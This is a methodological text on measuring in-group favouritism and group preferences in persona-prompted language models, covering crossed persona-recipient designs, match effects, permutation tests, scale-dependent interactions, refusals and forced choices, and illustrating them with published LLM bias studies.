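Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, fitted a model of this kind to yes-or-no decisions about people. They let the effects of age, gender and race vary between decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a loan.

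Leaving out the match slope can produce false findings. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with 24 sampled units and no interaction. Without the slope needed to test for an interaction, the regression falsely detected one in 17% of experiments with four answers per cell and in 40% with sixteen. In a larger design with sixteen answers per cell, the false positive rate was 24% with every slope except that one, 20% with no slopes, and 6% with that slope alone. If the software cannot fit the full model, the match slope is therefore the one to keep.

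With one answer per cell, a statistical model with slopes for persona, recipient and match cannot separate the match slope from noise. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models across languages and benchmarks, leaves out its highest-order interaction for this reason. A t-test on the scenario-level match effects avoids the problem.

Researchers who pool several language models also need to let the match effect vary between them, because opposite effects in different models could cancel out. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) crossed the language of a story with the language in which a model reasoned about who was at fault. The regression gave each model its own intercept but not its own slopes. The coefficient for the story's language was near zero because some models judged more harshly when the story was in Chinese and others judged more leniently.

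### Regressing on match alone

Unequal numbers of trials can create a false match effect, just as a missing cell can. The earlier model gives recipient A 60 and recipient B 50 whatever its persona. If the researcher has 300 trials of persona A with recipient A and 100 in each of the other three cells, the matched trials average (300 × 60 + 100 × 50)/400 = 57.5, and the mismatched trials average 55. A regression on match alone gives an effect of 2.5 points, and more data in the same proportions would only make this error more statistically significant. Adding the persona and recipient terms to the regression brings the estimate to zero.

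With three or more groups, unequal cell sizes also give some pairs of groups more weight than others. To weight every pair equally, the researcher can estimate each cell's mean and then apply the match contrast to those means.

The same error can hide favouritism. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine language models score one another's answers to 596 prompts. They illustrate the problem with a judge that gives each answer 0.8 times its quality and adds 0.25 if the answer is its own. If its own answers have a quality of 0.4 and other models' answers have a quality of 0.7, it scores them 0.57 and 0.56, so comparing the scores doesn't reveal the bias.

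Their regression therefore controls for each judge's leniency and for human ratings of every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. A persona grid doesn't need the human ratings because every recipient presents the same scenario.

### Shuffling whole rows and columns

The regression tests whether the match effect would hold in new scenarios. A permutation test checks whether pairing each group with itself produces a larger effect than pairing the groups at random. The researcher shuffles whole columns of the grid, treats the new diagonal as the matched cells, and recalculates the match effect. Hou and colleagues did this 10,000 times, shuffling rows as well. Each persona and recipient still appears once on the diagonal, so the main effects cancel in every shuffle.

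Suppose a model scores members of five religions 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 whatever its persona, plus 5 points if they share the persona's religion. There are 120 ways to pair the personas with the recipients. The true pairing gives a match effect of 5 and no other gives more than 2.5, so the p-value is 1/120, or 0.008.

Shuffling individual cells would scatter the 30s and 70s across the grid, and about a quarter of those shuffles would give a match effect of 5 or more. This procedure tests whether the cells are interchangeable, with no effect of persona or recipient. Large differences in how the model treats the religions can therefore hide a real match effect.

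Shuffling columns can also distinguish general favouritism from a feud between two personas. In the earlier grid, where personas A and B gave each other's groups 32 and every other cell was 50, the match effect was 6. Three of the six ways to pair personas with groups give a match effect of 6, so the p-value is 0.5. With enough scenarios, the same 6 points would be highly significant in the regression.

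The test needs enough groups to produce a small p-value. Four groups allow 24 pairings, so the p-value cannot fall below about 4%, and two groups allow only two pairings. Hou and colleagues' race grid has 18 names, which allow far more shuffles, but names for the same group tend to get similar scores. Shuffling the names separately treats them as 18 independent groups, which can make the result look too certain. Averaging the scores within each group first avoids this problem.

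With two groups, the researcher can randomise over scenarios instead. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, averaged the difference between women and men within each of 70 decisions, then flipped the signs of those averages at random 20,000 times. The same method works on match effects calculated for each scenario.

*Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) describes a related method that network researchers use, the quadratic assignment procedure. It normally applies the same shuffle to rows and columns. In a grid with one label per group, this keeps every matched cell on the diagonal, so the match effect never changes. Researchers using network software therefore need to check that it shuffles rows and columns separately.

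The persona and recipient terms are still needed with a permutation test. Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, simulated counts of messages between people who differed in how much they sent and received. When the regression omitted those differences, the permutation test kept false positives near 5% in their main condition but detected a real effect at most 32% of the time. Including them raised the detection rate to at least 99.9%.

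### How a scale can create an interaction

An interaction may depend on the units even when it is estimated correctly. The log-odds of a decision are the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. They are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. Suppose persona A raises the log-odds of approval by 2 for every recipient, and every persona gives recipient A log-odds 2 higher than recipient B. The next table shows this model on an easy task and on a stricter one that lowers all log-odds by 2.

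| Persona and recipient | Easy task, log-odds | Easy task, probability | Strict task, log-odds | Strict task, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 3 | 95% | 1 | 73% |
| A to B | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| B to A | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| B to B | −1 | 27% | −3 | 5% |
| Match effect | 0 | −12 points | 0 | +12 points |

There is no interaction in log-odds on either task, but in percentages the model seems to disfavour its persona's own group on the easy task and favour it on the strict one. This happens because a step of 2 in log-odds changes a probability by 46 percentage points in the middle of the range but by only 22 near either end.

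Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for memory experiments. Suppose recall falls faster in one condition than in another. This doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition, because psychologists observe the probability of a correct answer, not the quality of the memory behind it. Loftus drew four plausible curves relating memory quality to that probability. The difference in forgetting remained under two of them, vanished under the third, and reversed under the fourth.

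In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call an interaction removable if some increasing transformation of the scale eliminates it. They examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions from the 2008 volume of a psychology journal and classified only four as clearly nonremovable. Four of the 100 students and academics who completed their questionnaire recognised a removable interaction.

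A true reversal of preference between personas is not removable by rescaling. Suppose persona A gives recipient A more than recipient B, and persona B gives recipient B more than recipient A. Any increasing transformation of the cell values keeps both orders, so both in-group advantages stay positive, and so does the match effect, which is their average.

In any two-by-two grid, you can tell whether the sign of the match effect depends on the scale by checking which cells are highest and lowest. If the highest cell is matched and the lowest is mismatched, the match effect is positive on every increasing scale, because each matched cell can be paired with a mismatched cell that is no higher. If the highest and lowest cells are both matched, as in the log-odds example, the match effect is half the difference between the gap at the top of the range and the gap at the bottom (top minus bottom).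 A change of scale that stretches one of these gaps can then make the effect positive or negative.

In Wegner and Crano's experiment with dropped computer cards, the highest percentage was in a matched cell (75%) and the lowest was in a mismatched cell (17%), so the match effect does not depend on using percentages. The claim that white students had no preference is less certain. Wagenmakers and colleagues classify patterns in which one difference is zero as borderline, because a non-significant difference does not establish equality.

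The same check applies to main effects. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. In the earlier grid of 67, 53, 49 and 51, the smallest was the recipient's main effect of 6. Because the highest and lowest cells both belong to recipient A, compressing the top of the scale could erase that main effect, but not the match effect of 8.

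Larger grids allow a further check called double cancellation. Let x, y and z be three persona effects and a, b and c three recipient effects on a scale with no interaction. If x + b is at least y + c, and y + a is at least z + b, then adding the two inequalities shows that x + a must be at least z + c. In one of Loftus's examples, the first two comparisons hold (0.70 against 0.65, and 0.45 against 0.35) but the third fails (0.50 against 0.55). No increasing transformation can remove that interaction, even though all the rows have the same order and so do all the columns.

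These guarantees apply to transformations of the cell values, not of the individual answers. Scores of 5 and 5 have a lower mean than scores of 1 and 10, but their square roots have a higher mean. Taking logarithms of individual ratings before averaging them may therefore reverse a preference.

The right scale depends on the claim. Wagenmakers and colleagues don't object to interactions in the observed data, only to assuming that the underlying process has the same interactions. An auditor can report 12 percentage points as a real difference in approvals, because applicants receive approvals, not log-odds. To claim that the model is biased against applicants who share its persona's identity, the auditor would need a pattern that also holds on other reasonable scales.

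### Ceilings, floors and coarse ratings

A ceiling is an extreme case of the same problem. Suppose a model's inclinations to help are 11, 9, 9 and 7, which contain no interaction, but the scale stops at 10. The recorded scores are then 10, 9, 9 and 7, which give a match effect of −0.5. A floor shifts the match effect in the opposite direction.

Ceiling effects can also hide favouritism. In Chen's costless task, two models already gave the in-group nearly all ten points, so a stronger preference could hardly show. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that results at the extremes cannot support a claim of no difference. They suggest adjusting the task so that the groups start from similar scores, and checking the result on several plausible scales. For a persona grid, this would mean choosing requests that get middling ratings in the pilot.

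Rounding ratings to whole numbers hides some small differences and exaggerates others. If persona A's inclinations towards two recipients are 7.6 and 7.4, it answers 8 and 7. If persona B's are 7.9 and 7.7, it answers 8 to both. Both gaps are 0.2, but only persona A seems to have a preference. Such errors tend to average out over many varied scenarios, but not over repetitions of the same scenario.

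An ordinal regression does not assume that the steps between ratings are equal. It assumes a continuous scale underlies the ratings and estimates where on that scale each rating begins. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used one to check their results. However, an ordinal regression still tests the interaction on one particular scale, so it cannot rule out that a removable interaction is an effect of that scale.

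When a model outputs probabilities, the researcher can compare several measures of the same answers. Havinga tested six decision models, which return a probability for each option so that software can act on the most likely one. The models had no personas, so the results show general preferences. Five models gave women higher log-odds of a favourable decision than men, by 0.05 to 0.10. The difference in probability was at most 1.5 percentage points, and swapping the gender changed the most likely option in 1% to 3.5% of cases.

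Counting only top answers can also magnify a preference, just as setting the temperature to zero does. The model clef-flash put an average probability of 59% on "girl" rather than "boy" when guessing who wrote a child's phrase with no gender cue. Of its top answers that named either, 89% were "girl". An audit should report top answers if the application acts on them, but the probabilities better show how strong the preference is.

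### Refusals

Models refuse more often for some groups than for others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for harmful requests about religious groups, all the models tested refused most often when the group was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. In Hou and colleagues' race grid, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate reached 54% under one strict persona prompt, and most of these refusals came from Latino personas judging a Black person. Hou and colleagues excluded the refused accounts, so the gap score of 2.09 in that setting was calculated only from the remaining accounts.

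Suppose half the scenarios would score 40 and half would score 60, whatever the persona and recipient. Persona A refuses recipient B's requests in all the scenarios that would score 40. Dropping the refusals raises that cell's average from 50 to 60, and the match effect becomes 50 − 55 = −5. Persona A then appears more generous to recipient B than to recipient A, even though it refused half of recipient B's requests.

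Dropping those scenarios from all four cells makes every average 60 and removes the false effect, but the result then covers only scenarios without refusals. If a refusal leaves the recipient with nothing, a score of zero is more accurate. The cell then averages 30 and the match effect is +10. If the right score is unclear, the researcher can score refusals at 0 and then at 100, the ends of the scale, which here puts the match effect between −15 and +10. Analysing refusal as a separate yes-or-no outcome in the same crossed design would show the favouritism directly.

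### Forced choices

When a persona must choose between one recipient from group A and one from group B, it cannot be generous to both, so the persona has no main effect. In a logistic regression that predicts the choice of A, with the personas coded +1 and −1, the intercept measures the general preference for A and the persona's coefficient measures the match effect. Another term controls for the order of the options.

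With more options, each needs its own popularity parameter. Analysts of contingency tables use a model called quasi-independence, in which the choice depends only on each option's popularity, except in the matched cells, which have parameters of their own. A simpler version uses one match parameter for all groups:

log(expected count) = constant + persona + popularity of the option + match

Suppose that without a match effect, options A, B and C would get 60%, 30% and 10% of choices from every persona, and that matching doubles an option's odds.

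| Persona | Own option without a match effect | Own option with doubled odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| B | 30% | 46% | 16 points |
| C | 10% | 18% | 8 points |

The same match effect raises persona C's rate by half as many percentage points as persona B's, because the option that matches C is unpopular. Comparing each persona's rate with the chance rate of one in three would be more misleading, since it would suggest that C avoids the option that matches it.

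Wang and colleagues also report that their hosts picked partners whose personalities differed more from their own than random choice would produce. This comparison again does not account for popularity. The model cannot estimate a match effect for personalities that no host chose.

A forced choice can also produce a preference that would not appear otherwise. When clef-flash had to name a gender for the phrases without a cue, it answered "girl" 85% of the time, but it chose "can't tell" for every one of them once Havinga added that option. An audit of a system that can decline to answer should therefore include such an option.

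### Decisions to make before seeing the data

Analysis choices can change the result, so researchers should write them down after the pilot and before the main experiment. They should specify the contrast, such as the match effect with every group counting equally, as well as the main scale and the others that will serve as checks. They should also state how they will treat refusals, unreadable answers and personas that fail their manipulation check. If they choose an exclusion rule later, they could end up keeping the cells that favour one conclusion.

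Researchers who run multiple tests also need to plan for false positives. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested each of their nine judges at the 10% level, which would produce 0.9 false positives on average even if none of the judges were biased.

Havinga grouped the tests into two families, one for each main question, and applied Holm's correction within each. If a family has 15 tests, for example one for each combination of five models and three attributes, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/15, the next with 5%/14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the family at 5% or less, and it never detects fewer effects than the Bonferroni correction. Comparisons between pairs of groups can form a separate family if researchers specify this in advance.

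## When one group is favoured whatever the persona

Sometimes a full crossing shows a clear recipient main effect and a match effect close to zero. The model then treats one group better than the other, but not because that group resembles its persona. Rewriting the persona would not remove this preference, so an auditor has to find out what else about the group affects the model.

The main effect needs more scrutiny than the match effect. Anything that makes one recipient's version of the story more sympathetic, such as a likeable name or an extra detail, raises that recipient's score under every persona. This increase cancels out of the match effect but adds to the main effect. The auditor can treat the match effect as negligible only if it passes an equivalence test.

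### Mistrust of Eastern men in Israel

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Discrimination in a Segmented Society*, found this pattern among Israeli Jews. They compared Ashkenazi players, of European descent, with players of Eastern origin, whose families came from the Middle East. In the trust game, senders systematically mistrusted men of Eastern origin.

Both Ashkenazi and Eastern senders sent less to Eastern men. Favouring their own group could explain this among Ashkenazi senders, but it would have led Eastern senders to send more to Eastern men, so similarity cannot explain the result.

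A sender might hold money back because he dislikes the other player or because he expects little in return. To separate these motives, Fershtman and Gneezy used the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot give anything back. Dislike should reduce giving in both games, but expecting little in return should reduce it only in the trust game. They concluded from the dictator game that the mistrust came from a stereotype, not from a distaste for Eastern men. They also called the stereotype mistaken, because Eastern men's actual play did not justify it.

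The ultimatum game supports the same conclusion. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The discrimination changed direction, which Fershtman and Gneezy attributed to another ethnic stereotype. For example, a proposer who expects Eastern men to reject low offers has a reason to offer them more. Beliefs about how people will behave can lower transfers in one game and raise them in another, whereas a general dislike would be expected to lower them in both.

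The discrimination also came only from men. Reporting only the average over men and women would have understated it among men and wrongly attributed some of it to women.

The dictator game removes the expectation of a return, but other beliefs can still affect giving. A giver who disliked Eastern men but also thought they were poorer might give them the usual amount, because the two motives would offset each other. Feldman, Kricheli‐Katz and Porat's *Are All Types of Discrimination Created Equal?* separated more of the possible causes. A large random sample of Jewish Israelis played four games with partners who were women, Arabs, ultra-Orthodox Jews or Mizrahi Jews (those of Eastern origin). The dictator game measured negative emotions and inclinations towards fairness, the trust game measured mistrust, a competence game measured beliefs about ability and intelligence, and the fourth was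 a donation game. Because the sample included no Arab players, though, the games alone cannot show whether a result for Arab partners reflects favouritism towards fellow Jews or a view of Arabs that Arabs would share.

### Grids that contain both effects

Many real grids will contain a recipient main effect and a match effect together. The next table gives two invented examples.

| | Both personas favour group A | Only persona A favours a group |
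|---|---|---|
| A to A | 60 | 60 |
| A to B | 45 | 50 |
| B to A | 55 | 50 |
| B to B | 50 | 50 |
| Recipient A minus recipient B, under persona A | 15 | 10 |
| Recipient A minus recipient B, under persona B | 5 | 0 |
| Main effect of the recipient | 10 | 5 |
| Match effect | 5 | 5 |

If persona A gives recipient A 60 and recipient B 45, and persona B gives them 55 and 50, both personas favour group A. Recipient A averages 57.5 and recipient B 47.5, so the recipient main effect is 10. But persona A favours group A by 15 points and persona B by only 5. The matched cells average 55 and the mismatched cells 50, so the match effect is 5.

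Similarity affects this model's scores, but its general preference for group A is larger. Persona B is 10 points less favourable to group A than persona A is, but it still treats group A better than its own group. An auditor who looked only at persona B would miss the difference between the personas and might conclude that persona B has no loyalty to its own group.

The grid of 60, 50, 50 and 50 is harder to interpret because it fits more than one explanation. Persona A may favour its own group by 10 points while persona B favours neither. Alternatively, each persona may favour its own group by 5 points while the model also has a general preference of 5 points for group A. The two preferences would then add up to 10 points under persona A and cancel under persona B.

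Both readings predict these four numbers exactly, so further analysis of the numbers cannot distinguish the readings, but testing a neutral persona can. The neutral persona should treat the groups alike if only persona A has a preference, and should favour group A by 5 points if the model has a general preference for that group.

Let n be the neutral persona's score for recipient A minus its score for recipient B. Giving the model persona A changes that gap from n to 10, a shift of 10 − n towards its own group. Giving it persona B changes the gap from n to 0, a shift of n towards its own group. The two shifts always add up to 10, twice the match effect, so measuring n shows how much each persona contributes to that effect.

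| Neutral persona's gap in favour of A | Shift from persona A | Shift from persona B | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Only persona A favours its own group |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Both favour their own group equally, and the model generally prefers A |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | The model prefers A by default, and only persona B changes this |

In the bottom row, only persona B changes the model's behaviour relative to the neutral persona. Without the neutral persona, the row would be easy to misread, because B scores everyone 50 and so looks impartial. Values between these rows are also possible, and telling them apart takes a large experiment, as does detecting a one-sided pattern.

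Wegner and Crano's experiment with dropped computer cards has the same ambiguity, since Black students favoured Black experimenters and white students helped both equally. The recipient main effect and the match effect are both 29 percentage points. The simpler description is that only Black students had a preference, because it doesn't require two preferences that cancel out. But white students could have slightly favoured white experimenters while also sharing a general tendency to help Black ones. Every bystander has a race, so the experiment has no neutral row that could distinguish the two descriptions.

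A third group can sometimes help where there is no neutral person. *Ethnic bias, economic success and trust* describes experiments in Germany in which people of German parentage discriminated against people of Eastern European descent, and twice as much against people of Turkish descent. Neither minority discriminated against people of German parentage. If the experiments had included only German and Turkish players, this would look like one-sided favouritism by the majority.

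However, each minority also trusted the other minority less than its own group, so players of Turkish descent were not impartial in general. A higher general trust in people of German parentage may have offset an ordinary preference for their own group. Or the two minorities may have distrusted each other in particular. Adding more minorities to the experiment would help to separate these explanations.

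### Lower trust in White and male personas

Both effects appear in Li and colleagues' experiments on science questions and contested claims. In terms of the crossed design, the agent that may change its mind has the persona, and the agent it is responding to is the recipient.

Before crossing the personas, Li and colleagues tested each one against an agent with no persona. They called a persona trustworthy if that agent often adopted its position, which is a recipient effect measured under a neutral persona. They called a persona insistent if it often kept its own position when the other agent disagreed, which measures the persona's own effect with the recipient unlabelled.

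The table shows how often, in percent, the agent without a persona changed its stance on a contested claim.

| Persona of the agent arguing | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 38.3 | 75.4 |
| White | 66.4 | 34.6 | 72.5 |
| Black | 77.5 | 47.5 | 82.1 |
| Hispanic | 76.3 | 40.2 | 79.2 |
| Asian | 78.7 | 42.8 | 79.4 |
| Man | 71.6 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Woman | 77.0 | 44.6 | 80.4 |

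White personas were the least trusted of the four races on all three models, for both science questions and contested claims. Men were the least trusted of the five genders on GPT-4o and Gemini in both tasks. On DeepSeek, however, men were the most trusted gender on science questions, and non-binary personas were trusted slightly less than men on contested claims.

Every persona used the same opening arguments, so better arguments cannot explain these differences. Li and colleagues compare the results to public distrust of elites. Such distrust in the training data could have produced the pattern, but they did not test this.

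White personas were 1.5 to 3.7 points less persuasive than an agent with no persona, while personas of other races were 1.9 to 10.8 points more persuasive. On GPT-4o in particular, the gap seems to come more from extra trust in the other groups than from distrust of White personas. However, the models may have treated an agent with no persona as White, in which case the two would score similarly whatever the cause of the gap. Male personas were more persuasive than an agent with no persona on all three models, but less persuasive than female ones.

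Li and colleagues then gave both agents personas and tested every combination. The next table shows how often an agent adopted its partner's position, in percent. Each cell gives the average over all pairs, then the average over pairs with the same persona.

| Task and attribute | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, gender | 85.9 / 86.3 | 56.3 / 56.5 | 54.7 / 56.9 |
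| Science questions, race | 84.6 / 86.5 | 60.5 / 58.0 | 56.9 / 62.6 |
| Contested claims, gender | 68.1 / 71.8 | 43.5 / 48.8 | 72.3 / 79.8 |
| Contested claims, race | 64.0 / 69.8 | 33.7 / 46.0 | 75.9 / 79.2 |

On contested claims, GPT-4o agents with the same racial persona agreed 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.0% across all pairs. The overall average includes the matched pairs, so the match effect, measured against mismatched pairs alone, is larger, at 7.7 points. GPT-4o also trusted Black personas 11.1 points more than White ones. If every race favoured its own by the same amount, a White agent would still yield to a Black partner about 3 points more often than to a White one, and a Black agent would do so about 19 points more often. GPT-4o would then resemble the grid of 60, 45, 55 and 50, in which both personas favour the same group but to different degrees.

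The one exception to the preference for the same persona is Gemini on science questions, where agents of the same race agreed 58.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% over all pairs, and the match effect was −3.3 points. Gemini's results for gender on the same questions are the closest to a pure recipient effect. The match effect was about a quarter of a point, but trust ranged from 43.6% for men to 54.4% for non-binary personas. These trust scores come from an agent without a persona, so they are not quite the main effect in the crossed grid. However, Li and colleagues report that agents still conformed less to men and White personas when both sides had personas.

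### Comparisons that leave out half the grid

In longer conversations, Li and colleagues compared how often Black agents persuaded White ones with how often White agents persuaded Black ones. By the fifth round, Black agents succeeded nearly 10 percentage points more often on GPT-4o and Gemini, and 24 points more often on DeepSeek. When more agents joined in persuading, the gap on Gemini grew from 10 to 27 points.

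These gaps contain no information about similarity. Let P be +1 if the agent being persuaded is White and −1 if it is Black, and let R be the same code for the agent doing the persuading. With the equation for a two-by-two grid,

Black persuades White = g + a − b − c

White persuades Black = g − a + b − c

difference = 2a − 2b

Both pairs are mismatched, so P × R is −1 in each, and the −c cancels in the difference. The difference is the sum of two main effects: how much more easily White agents change their minds (2a) and how much more persuasive Black agents are (−2b).

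The tests with one persona provide an estimate of each part. On GPT-4o, the White persona was persuaded by an unlabelled agent 2.4 points more often than the Black persona, and the Black persona was 11.1 points more persuasive, for a total of 13.5 points. On Gemini, the White persona was persuaded 1.7 points less often and the Black persona was 12.9 points more persuasive, for a total of 11.2. Both totals are near the observed gap of almost 10 points, although the conversations were longer and the prompts differed. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from greater trust in Black personas, not from White personas being easier to persuade.

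Li and colleagues also found that White agents were better at persuading other White agents than at persuading Black ones, on all three models, and described this as in-group favouritism. But this comparison includes only White persuaders:

White persuades White − White persuades Black = 2a + 2c

The result is the persona's main effect plus the match effect, so White agents might succeed more with each other only because White personas are easier to persuade. The invented percentages below show how.

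| Agent being persuaded | White persuader | Black persuader |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50 | 60 |
| Black | 40 | 50 |

White persuaders succeed with 50% of White agents and 40% of Black agents, while Black persuaders succeed with 60% of White agents and 50% of Black agents. Both groups do better with White agents, so the gap for White persuaders alone doesn't show same-race favouritism. The matched and mismatched cells both average 50%, so the match effect is zero. A claim of favouritism among White persuaders therefore requires the same comparison for Black persuaders. Fully crossing four races gives much better evidence of favouritism because it includes every matched and mismatched pair.

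A preference unrelated to similarity can lead agents to wrong answers. When two GPT-4o agents reached agreement, their answer was right 66.7% of the time if the Black agent had started with the correct answer, and 57.7% if the White agent had. For Gemini, the figures were 67.3% and 50.5%. With four Gemini agents, however, the gap reversed, to 58.5% and 68.4%, and with six the reversal was larger. A recipient main effect found in two-agent conversations may therefore not hold in larger groups.

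### A political lean and what personas do to it

Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, measured how much of a model's existing political lean remains when it is assigned an identity. They asked models to rate their agreement with six statements of Democratic values and six of Republican values on a scale from −3 to +3, repeating each 100 times. These are the averages for GPT-4o.

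| Persona | Democratic statements | Republican statements | Lean towards Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.43 | −1.53 | 3.96 |
| Democrat | 2.84 | −2.54 | 5.38 |
| Republican | −0.54 | 0.90 | −1.44 |

The Democratic lean persisted when the prompt told the model that it was a human, a political independent, or both a Democrat and a Republican, in either order. A Republican persona alone reversed the lean, but the model then favoured Republicans by only 1.44 points, compared with 5.38 points for Democrats under a Democratic persona.

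Excluding the row without a persona, the main effect of the statement's party is 1.97 points and the match effect is 3.41. Matching matters more than the general lean, though the lean still shows in the difference between the two personas. The main effect is only half the 3.96-point lean of the model without a persona, because the scale limits how far that lean can grow. The Democratic persona could add at most 2.04 points before reaching the maximum of 6, and it added 1.42. The Republican persona had far more room and moved the lean 5.40 points in the opposite direction. Averaging the two personas therefore understates the model's original lean.

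The same limit affects the main conclusion of the published version. *I Am Not Them* (2026) reports that bias against the other side is as strong as bias towards one's own. The data support the claim that the two biases are about equal, but not that hostility is stronger. The Democratic persona lowered agreement with Republican statements by about 1.0, more than twice the 0.41 by which it raised agreement with Democratic ones, but agreement with Democratic statements could rise by only 0.57. As a share of the room available, the rise was 72% and the fall was 69%. For the Republican persona, the shares were 54% and 55%.

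Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten hostile generalisations, half about women and half about men. The next table reverses the signs, so a higher number means GPT-4o rejected the hostility more firmly.

| Persona | Hostility towards women | Hostility towards men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| Woman | 2.43 | 0.54 | 1.89 |
| Man | 2.08 | 1.80 | 0.28 |

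Every persona was more protective of women, but the man persona less strongly so. The main effect of the target's gender was about 1.1 points and the match effect about 0.8, which is the mixed pattern again.

The match effect is more trustworthy than the main effect because the statements about men and women make different claims. "Women are too easily offended" may be a cruder claim than one about men wanting a traditional relationship at home. Such a difference would raise the protection of women under every persona and so contribute to the main effect. Exchanging "men" and "women" in each statement would remove this problem.

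Dong and colleagues propose reducing bias by giving a model the identity of the group it disfavours. Telling GPT-4o that it was a man cut the gender gap from 1.52 to 0.28, while an explicit instruction not to discriminate cut it to 0.43. The man persona's gap is small because its preference for its own group (0.8) nearly cancels the model's general preference for women (1.1). The remedy works only when these two preferences are similar in size. For politics, the Republican persona turned a lean of 3.96 towards one party into a lean of 1.44 towards the other.

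All these results concern agreement with statements, and a model that disagrees with Republican values may still treat Republicans fairly. The party prompts also told the model what to believe about government services, which made some of the answers predictable. When the prompt gave only the party label or only the belief, the effects went in the same direction but were much smaller.

Other evidence suggests that personas can also differ in the kind of bias they show. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues) examined the language of five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-3.1. Conservative personas showed more hostility towards the out-group, and liberal personas showed more solidarity with the in-group. Only a grid with an unlabelled recipient could reveal this difference.

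### Testing the explanations against one another

Suppose a model gives group A 10 points more than group B under every persona. This result has at least four possible explanations. The model may associate group A with needing more help or being more reliable. Its training may have led it to favour groups that have suffered discrimination. Its trained identity as an assistant may resemble group A and still affect its answers when it adopts a persona. Or the model may not have adopted the personas at all.

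A model that ignores its persona will show no match effect, but this doesn't explain why it prefers group A. The researcher has to rule this problem out first, because otherwise the results about similarity mean little. The researcher can check by giving each persona a task without a recipient, as described earlier, such as planning a week. If a Christian and a Muslim persona produce identical plans, the grid has in effect measured the same neutral persona twice. If the plans differ as expected but both personas prefer group A by 10 points, the researcher can look for another explanation.

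Beliefs about need or reliability should matter less once the prompt states the relevant facts. In the rent example, one version could say that both tenants have the same income and savings, and another that both have paid on time for six years. Comparing the two would show which belief matters. If the gap falls from 10 points to 3 when the prompt includes the payment record, a belief about reliability probably accounted for most of the gap.

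The German experiments ran a test of this kind by telling players that the other person was rich. This reduced discrimination by the ethnic majority, as one would expect if the majority had seen minorities as undeserving poor. But *Ethnic bias, economic success and trust* reports that the information could increase mistrust within minorities. Wealth may have affected trust for reasons unrelated to the stereotype. A researcher should therefore give the same fact about every recipient and check each persona separately, since an average could hide opposite reactions.

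Another test compares a loan, as in the trust game, with a gift, as in the dictator game. If a model lends less to members of group B only because it predicts they are less likely to repay, it should still give them as much as anyone else. If it also gives them less, predicted repayment cannot be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues tried to rule out differences in competence by testing each persona alone on the science questions. Gemini's accuracy varied by only 2.2 points between genders, while trust varied by 10.8 points. This shows that the personas were about equally able, but a stereotype about ability can be wrong, as it was in Israel. A better test would tell the agent that its partner had answered 80% of similar questions correctly, whatever the partner's race or gender, and see whether the gap in trust closed.

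A trained norm of favouring disadvantaged groups could explain why models trusted White and male personas less, and why the recruiters in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's study scored Black candidates above White ones. But beliefs about need could produce a similar pattern in requests for help, so researchers have to separate disadvantage from need.

Researchers can use invented groups to test whether a model has a norm of favouring disadvantaged groups. The prompt could introduce two fictional peoples and state that one was long excluded from public life, with the two swapping roles in half the trials. Both applicants would have the same income and payment record. A model with this norm should prefer whichever people the prompt describes as excluded. Stereotypes about real groups cannot affect the choice directly, although the model might still infer needs that the prompt did not mention.

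Researchers can also compare a base model with the assistant trained from it. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found that instruction tuning often reduced the difference in sentiment between in-groups and out-groups, but differences in toxicity were more persistent. If a preference for disadvantaged recipients appeared only after instruction tuning, the tuning would be a likely cause. But tuning also gives the model its identity as an assistant, so this comparison cannot separate a learned norm from a preference for recipients who resemble the assistant.

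When the model's default identity still affects its choices under an assigned persona, the recipient main effect is a match effect with an identity the researcher did not assign. Soffer and colleagues' finding that models conformed more to AI than to human majorities could be an example. To test this explanation, a researcher can strengthen the opposing persona in steps, from a single line to a full life story, while keeping the recipients the same. The preference should start near its level under the neutral persona, then shrink or reverse as the opposing persona becomes stronger.

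A party label combined with a stated belief moved GPT-4o's political answers much further than either did alone. But the belief also indicated how to answer, so a better experiment would strengthen the persona with details of family, work and childhood that do not mention politics.

The following table summarises what each explanation predicts once the persona has passed its checks.

| Change to the experiment | Belief about need or reliability | Norm of favouring disadvantaged groups | Default identity showing through |
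|---|---|---|---|
| State the same finances and payment record for everyone | Preference shrinks | Preference remains | Preference remains |
| Use invented groups with equal records, one described as excluded | No preference | Prefers the excluded group | No preference, if neither resembles the assistant |
| Strengthen the opposing persona without mentioning the recipients' group | Little change | Little change | Preference shrinks or reverses |

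The predictions about stronger personas are the least certain. A detailed persona may include its own beliefs about who repays debts, or may reject a norm the assistant follows. A smaller preference under a strong persona is therefore good evidence that the preference comes from the default identity only if it also persisted when recipients had equal records and did not appear with the invented groups.

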